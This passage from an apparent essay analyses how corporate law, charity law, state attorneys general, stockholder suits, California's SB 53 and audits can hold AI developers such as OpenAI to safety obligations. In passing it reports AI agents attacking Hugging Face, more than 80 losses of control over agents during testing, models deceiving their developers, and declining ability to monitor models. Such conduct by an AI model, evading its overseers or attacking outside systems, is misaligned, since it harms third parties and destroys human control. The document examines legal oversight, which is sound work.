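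- **Liability for parent companies or shareholders.** This works best when they have money of their own and can control what the company does.
- **Safety regulation.** Companies must take precautions whatever their assets, but regulators have to know which precautions to require. Companies also don't pay for the harm that remains, so they may still do too much of a risky activity.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returned to those two policies and found the same trade-offs. Insurance seems particularly difficult for AI because, although an insurer can check whether a factory has sprinklers, it would struggle to judge whether a developer had tested a new model well enough.

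### Shareholders who would rather wait

The example assumed that investors care only about money. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should generally make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and leave shareholders to do good with their share. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that this works only when someone else can undo the damage as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, a Walmart shareholder worried about mass killings might achieve more by stopping the company's sales of high-capacity gun magazines than by donating her dividends to gun control. The same reasoning may apply to a dangerous AI model, because donations can't get it back once criminals have a copy.

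In their model, a shareholder who feels responsible for a decision gives some weight to the harm it does to others. She votes for the less harmful option if that weight is greater than the extra profit divided by the harm. For the small developer, the extra profit is $40 million and the expected harm is $190 million, so the threshold is about 0.21. A shareholder who counts a dollar of harm to strangers as more than about 21 cents of her own money would vote to hold the AI model back.

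That level of altruism isn't extreme. Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* adds that a vote would make it harder for managers to present their own preferences as ethics, since shareholders who cared only about profit could reject them. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales also point to shareholders who have pushed companies toward actions that may lower the companies' market value.

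Voting would help less at the main AI developers. Founders control most of the votes at Meta and on general matters at Anthropic, so other shareholders can't win without them. Meta's board opposed four shareholder proposals about wider harms in 2022 alone. A company also can't easily hold a vote two weeks before a release, or publish the details of a dangerous flaw for shareholders to study. Shareholders could instead vote on a general rule, such as a ban on releases when safeguards fail a set test. Even then, protecting the people at risk would depend on shareholders being willing to give up profit from the release.

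### Duties to everyone

If shareholders can't be relied on, the law could give directors a duty to everyone the company affects. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021) that this would make things worse for the people it was meant to help. They support stronger protection for workers, customers and the environment, but want it to come from laws, regulations and taxes.

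Bebchuk and Tallarita first object that such a duty leaves managers to decide who counts as affected and what to do when those people's interests conflict. A director could defend the release by pointing to patients who need a new drug, or defend a delay by pointing to hospitals that fear an attack. A director who can justify either decision is hard to hold to account. Directors and chief executives also have strong financial reasons to favor shareholders, so Bebchuk and Tallarita don't expect them to use this freedom to benefit anyone else.

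Bebchuk and Tallarita tested the idea on a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, which promised to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Most of the chief executives had signed without asking their boards to approve it, and the companies' governance guidelines mostly continued to put shareholders first. They conclude that the statement was largely for show.

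This is good evidence about promises that commit a company to nothing, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which put their missions into legal documents and gave power to people outside the ordinary shareholder vote. On safety, OpenAI's directors may also consider only the mission, so they don't balance everyone's interests. But the point about incentives still applies wherever directors own stock, and the point about accountability applies whether or not they do.

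Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that trust in well-meaning companies will delay laws that would do more good. That is hard to test, because nobody can observe the laws that would otherwise have passed. Hart and Zingales, by contrast, doubt that governments regulate well, and see action by companies as a reasonable substitute where political change is difficult.

Leo Strine, the former Delaware chief justice, has moved closer to their view. As a judge, he urged people who wanted to protect workers and the environment to seek regulation. According to Laster, he has since argued that companies' political power makes regulation less effective, and he now supports wider use of PBCs. His concern is reasonable, but a new duty inside the company faces a similar obstacle. The small developer's investors would have to accept an expected loss of $40 million to adopt it voluntarily, while a legislature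 could impose it without their consent.

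## Whether public law can protect those outside the bargain

Bebchuk and Tallarita want outsiders protected by laws that companies can't opt out of. A ban on releasing dangerous models would bind the small developer regardless of its charter or its contracts with investors.

Such a law still needs an enforcer who finds out about the danger in time and can impose a cost greater than the profit from ignoring the danger. In the United States, the candidates are state attorneys general, donors to a charity, stockholders who sue directors for neglecting the law, and the officials and employees to whom new AI safety statutes give a role.

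### What the attorneys general can enforce

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. He therefore has authority over the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had won concessions that would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and make safety a priority.

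OpenAI can't end the 2025 agreement unless both sides consent in writing. If OpenAI broke a promise, Bonta could ask the San Francisco Superior Court to order it to comply. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, but it reserves all the attorney general's other rights, so he could also sue the nonprofit's directors under charity law. In Delaware, Kathy Jennings could ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abused its powers. She is unlikely to do this to OpenAI because it would damage the charity, whose stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion.

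The agreement gives California Attorney General Bonta some information in advance. The nonprofit must notify him 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own power to choose directors, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the plan. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter. But the agreement does not entitle him to notice before OpenAI releases a model or restarts a training run, so he might first hear about the hospital model from the news.

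Two of OpenAI's promises came due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The first was that a second director, after Zico Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9 met this requirement about six weeks early, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreement. But the agreement refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's board. The report card accepts that Christiano counts but points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

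The second promise was to publish a report at least once a year showing OpenAI's progress toward its mission. OpenAI had not published one by early September, when Not For Private Gain reviewed its record. The campaign asked for details of how the Safety and Security Committee had used its powers and what OpenAI counts as a safety decision. The agreement requires neither, so OpenAI could meet its obligation with a report that said little about either.

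The campaign reviewed 20 commitments and could confirm that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed compliance with another eight because it had seen no evidence of a breach. Outsiders can check that OpenAI still has its headquarters in San Francisco, but not whether the SSC still has its contractual right to block a release. Bonta should know more, since OpenAI had to give him that contract.

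He could also agree to weaken these protections. If OpenAI asked for changes before a public offering, as Jesse Fried thinks it might, a later attorney general could consent to them. The public could vote that person out but would have no right to stop the change.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability."

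The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, for allegedly misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and of public nuisance, which means conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with a whole community. Either claim can be brought against any kind of business. Bonta doesn't have to show that a director was disloyal or that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement, and OpenAI's investors can't waive either claim.

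The nuisance claim comes closest to protecting the people the small developer left out of its calculations. California says that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than good to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A judge who accepted that argument would count losses that neither OpenAI nor its investors had to bear.

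The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An order to stop certain kinds of testing might cost OpenAI more than the penalties, because it could slow the development of new models.

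No court has ruled on these allegations. The 80 incidents are OpenAI's own count of times it lost control during testing, and most may have harmed nobody. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

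Bonta disputes the last point. He says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, even an official with the power to demand documents can struggle to learn what happened inside an AI developer.

The California Attorney General still moved quickly by the standards of government litigation. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena about a month after he opened a formal investigation, and he sued four months after the attack. But OpenAI had restarted its largest training run in August, well before any judge could have considered whether that was safe.

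Frazier's doubt that attorneys general have the political will to act looks weaker than it did in 2025. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI over its business practices and effects on users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). At least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT before California filed its case. Jennings has also sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). But most of these actions concern harm to ChatGPT's users, and an office willing to sue over that may still lack people who can judge whether a training run is safe.

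### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose as a private citizen. He had co-founded the organization and given it tens of millions of dollars before leaving its board in 2018. His main claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by accepting money for a charitable purpose and then using it to build a business for private profit. OpenAI denied that his gifts came with the conditions he described and argued that he had sued too late.

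A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, as Gioino reports. The verdict does not establish that donors can never enforce a charity's duties. A donor may lose because she waited too long or because the charity never accepted her conditions, and neither result determines whether a court will hear the next donor's case. The verdict also doesn't bind the attorneys general, who were not parties.

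Donors generally can't sue over a gift unless they kept some right to enforce its terms or gave the money in trust for a specific purpose. California lets its attorney general authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue on the public's behalf. A relator can supply money and lawyers that the state lacks, but the attorney general decides who gets permission. A hospital that had never donated to OpenAI would probably need that permission to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose.

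Musk could afford a long lawsuit, which few donors could. He also owned xAI, which competes with OpenAI, so he stood to gain if the case weakened his rival. A court can deal with this by sending any recovery to the charity instead of the plaintiff, but it can't make a competitor choose the case that would help the public most.

The trial did reveal useful information, including Kolter's testimony about the SSC's two formal requests to delay models. *OpenAI Report Card* also draws on evidence from the case about a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the 2025 agreement. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all owned stakes in Cerebras, and D'Angelo had been a member of the SSC the month before. OpenAI may have needed the chips and paid a fair price for them. But these stakes bear on whether the directors are independent, and the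 attorneys general can follow up on them even though Musk lost.

### Directors who neglect the law

A safety statute can also give stockholders grounds to sue, because directors are disloyal if they knowingly fail to monitor whether the company is obeying the law. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, from a 1996 Delaware case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million after authorities accused it of paying doctors for referrals. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that brought the company no money. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

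For more than twenty years, boards had little to fear from their duty of oversight. That changed somewhat with Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products. Management had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this didn't show that the board itself had tried to monitor the problem. It allowed the lawsuit to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

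A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors had allegedly treated the first crash mainly as a threat to Boeing's reputation. The court found that stockholders had adequately alleged that the board lacked a safety reporting system and that it had ignored a warning.

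In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The duty normally covers an officer's own area of responsibility and requires them to report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. An AI developer's head of safety, if she is an officer, could cite this decision if the chief executive told her to keep a failed test from the directors. Most safety researchers aren't officers, so the decision would give them less support.

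A safety statute matters here because courts distinguish breaking the law from taking a business risk. In 2020, hackers used software from SolarWinds to get into its customers' networks. Stockholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity, and a Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the stockholders had not alleged that the company broke any cybersecurity law. If no statute covered dangerous releases, directors of the small developer could similarly argue that they knew the hospital model's safeguards failed one time in twenty and decided that the profit justified the risk.

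Suppose a statute banned the release of any model whose safeguards failed more than 1% of the time in tests. If the directors knew the model had exceeded that limit and launched it anyway, they would be deliberately breaking the law, so neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause would protect them. They could also be liable if they had never arranged to be told the test results. If the company paid a fine of only $1 million but lost $300 million in contracts after an attack, a stockholder could still seek the $300 million from the directors on the company's behalf.

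The hospitals would receive none of it. Blue Bell's directors and officers settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. The money went to the companies, and the families of the customers who died had to bring their own lawsuits. The threat of a Caremark claim can still protect outsiders by making directors more careful, but only if stockholders have a realistic chance of success.

Judges dismiss most Caremark claims, and stockholders have almost never won one at trial. Stockholders have to allege specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question witnesses, and they often rely on board minutes for those facts. In 2025, Delaware narrowed the range of company records that stockholders can usually inspect. Even the McDonald's case ended in dismissal, after Vice Chancellor Laster found that the directors had responded to the warnings. A board that receives regular safety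 reports and makes some attempt to act on them will probably avoid liability, even if its response proves inadequate.

### SB 53 and the frameworks companies write

California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, sets some of the legal requirements that directors would have to monitor. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an AI system, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

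A developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so it would not count under that part of the definition, but another part covers models that deceive their developers in certain dangerous ways.

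As enacted, SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. The hospital model would earn $2 billion in its first quarter, so a single maximum penalty would equal about 65 minutes of revenue. The statute's larger effect may be on directors, since a company that knowingly ignores its framework is breaking the law.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public, they can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The company may not retaliate, and they can sue if it does. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and report regularly on its use to officers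 and directors.

These protections might cover a researcher's warning to her managers that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. They are less likely to cover what she told an outside research group such as METR, which the law does not list as a recipient. The distinction could matter to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, since one of them said the company had objected to his communications with METR.

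The biggest weakness of SB 53 is that companies write the frameworks they must follow. OpenAI already had a document called the Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published a second one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers the new document weaker in several ways:

- The older framework calls for OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, but the new one leaves this out.
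- The older framework commits OpenAI to outside testing. The new one says it "may solicit and obtain input".
- The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one applies mainly to models it releases to others.

The last difference is particularly important because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. OpenAI could have had a harmless reason to write a separate document, since a legal filing has to be precise and the older framework was out of date. But a developer that faces penalties only for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less.

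Even a narrow framework can lead to disputes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in September 2026 that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A private group can compare published promises with published documents, but it can't itself sue for penalties under SB 53.

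California's unfair competition law partly closes this gap because it covers misleading statements wherever a company makes them. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models safely. If he wins, removing a promise from the official framework won't protect a company that keeps repeating it elsewhere. Companies could respond by keeping their promises or by saying less about safety.

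### Audits and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 uses audits, so the public would not have to rely entirely on a developer's account of itself. An auditor who only compared the framework with the company's paperwork would add little. To judge the hospital model, she would need to see the raw test results and perhaps repeat some tests. She would also need to be able to report a failure without losing her next contract. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked Newsom to add independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

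The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord that CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes as a "statement of principles" on internal controls. The accord also calls for an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

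The accord could still affect later lawsuits. A board committee on safety would produce minutes and reports, which stockholders could use to show that directors knew about a danger. But the committee could also protect the directors, because a board that sets one up can more easily argue that it made a good-faith effort, even if the committee rarely challenges management. The boards of Blue Bell and Boeing were vulnerable partly because they had no such committee.

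| Channel | Who can act | On what information | With what sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 agreement and charity law | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Notices, meetings and subpoenas | Court orders and suits against directors |
| Unfair competition and nuisance | California's attorney general, among others | Subpoenas, tips and public statements | Court orders, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation for unfair competition |
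| Charitable trust | Donors in some cases, or a relator | Documents and testimony from the lawsuit | Court orders and money returned to the charity |
| Duty of oversight | Stockholders, on the company's behalf | Board minutes and public reports | Damages paid to the company |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general; employees, if the company retaliates | Frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
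| White House accord | Nobody | Internal controls and an external auditor | None |

### Enforcement after the harm

Most of these channels work best after something has gone wrong. That may be enough for a $20 million accident at a rich company, which can pay the victims and change its behavior. The channels are far less useful for an attack that bankrupts the developer or a loss of control that nobody can reverse. An attorney general can ask a judge for an urgent order before a release, but would need evidence of the danger, most of which the company holds.

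Companies may also look less hard for problems, or describe them more vaguely, if they expect to be sued over the failures they report. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents became one of the most damaging facts in California's complaint. Lawmakers could reduce penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and increase them for those it hides, although they would still need a way to find the hidden ones.

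State enforcement also faces opposition from Washington. In 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, but Congress could override state AI laws, and if it did so without replacing them, the voluntary accord would become more important. Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general have instead asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. A federal regulator with the power to inspect models before release could act earlier than the officials and plaintiffs who can sue OpenAI now.
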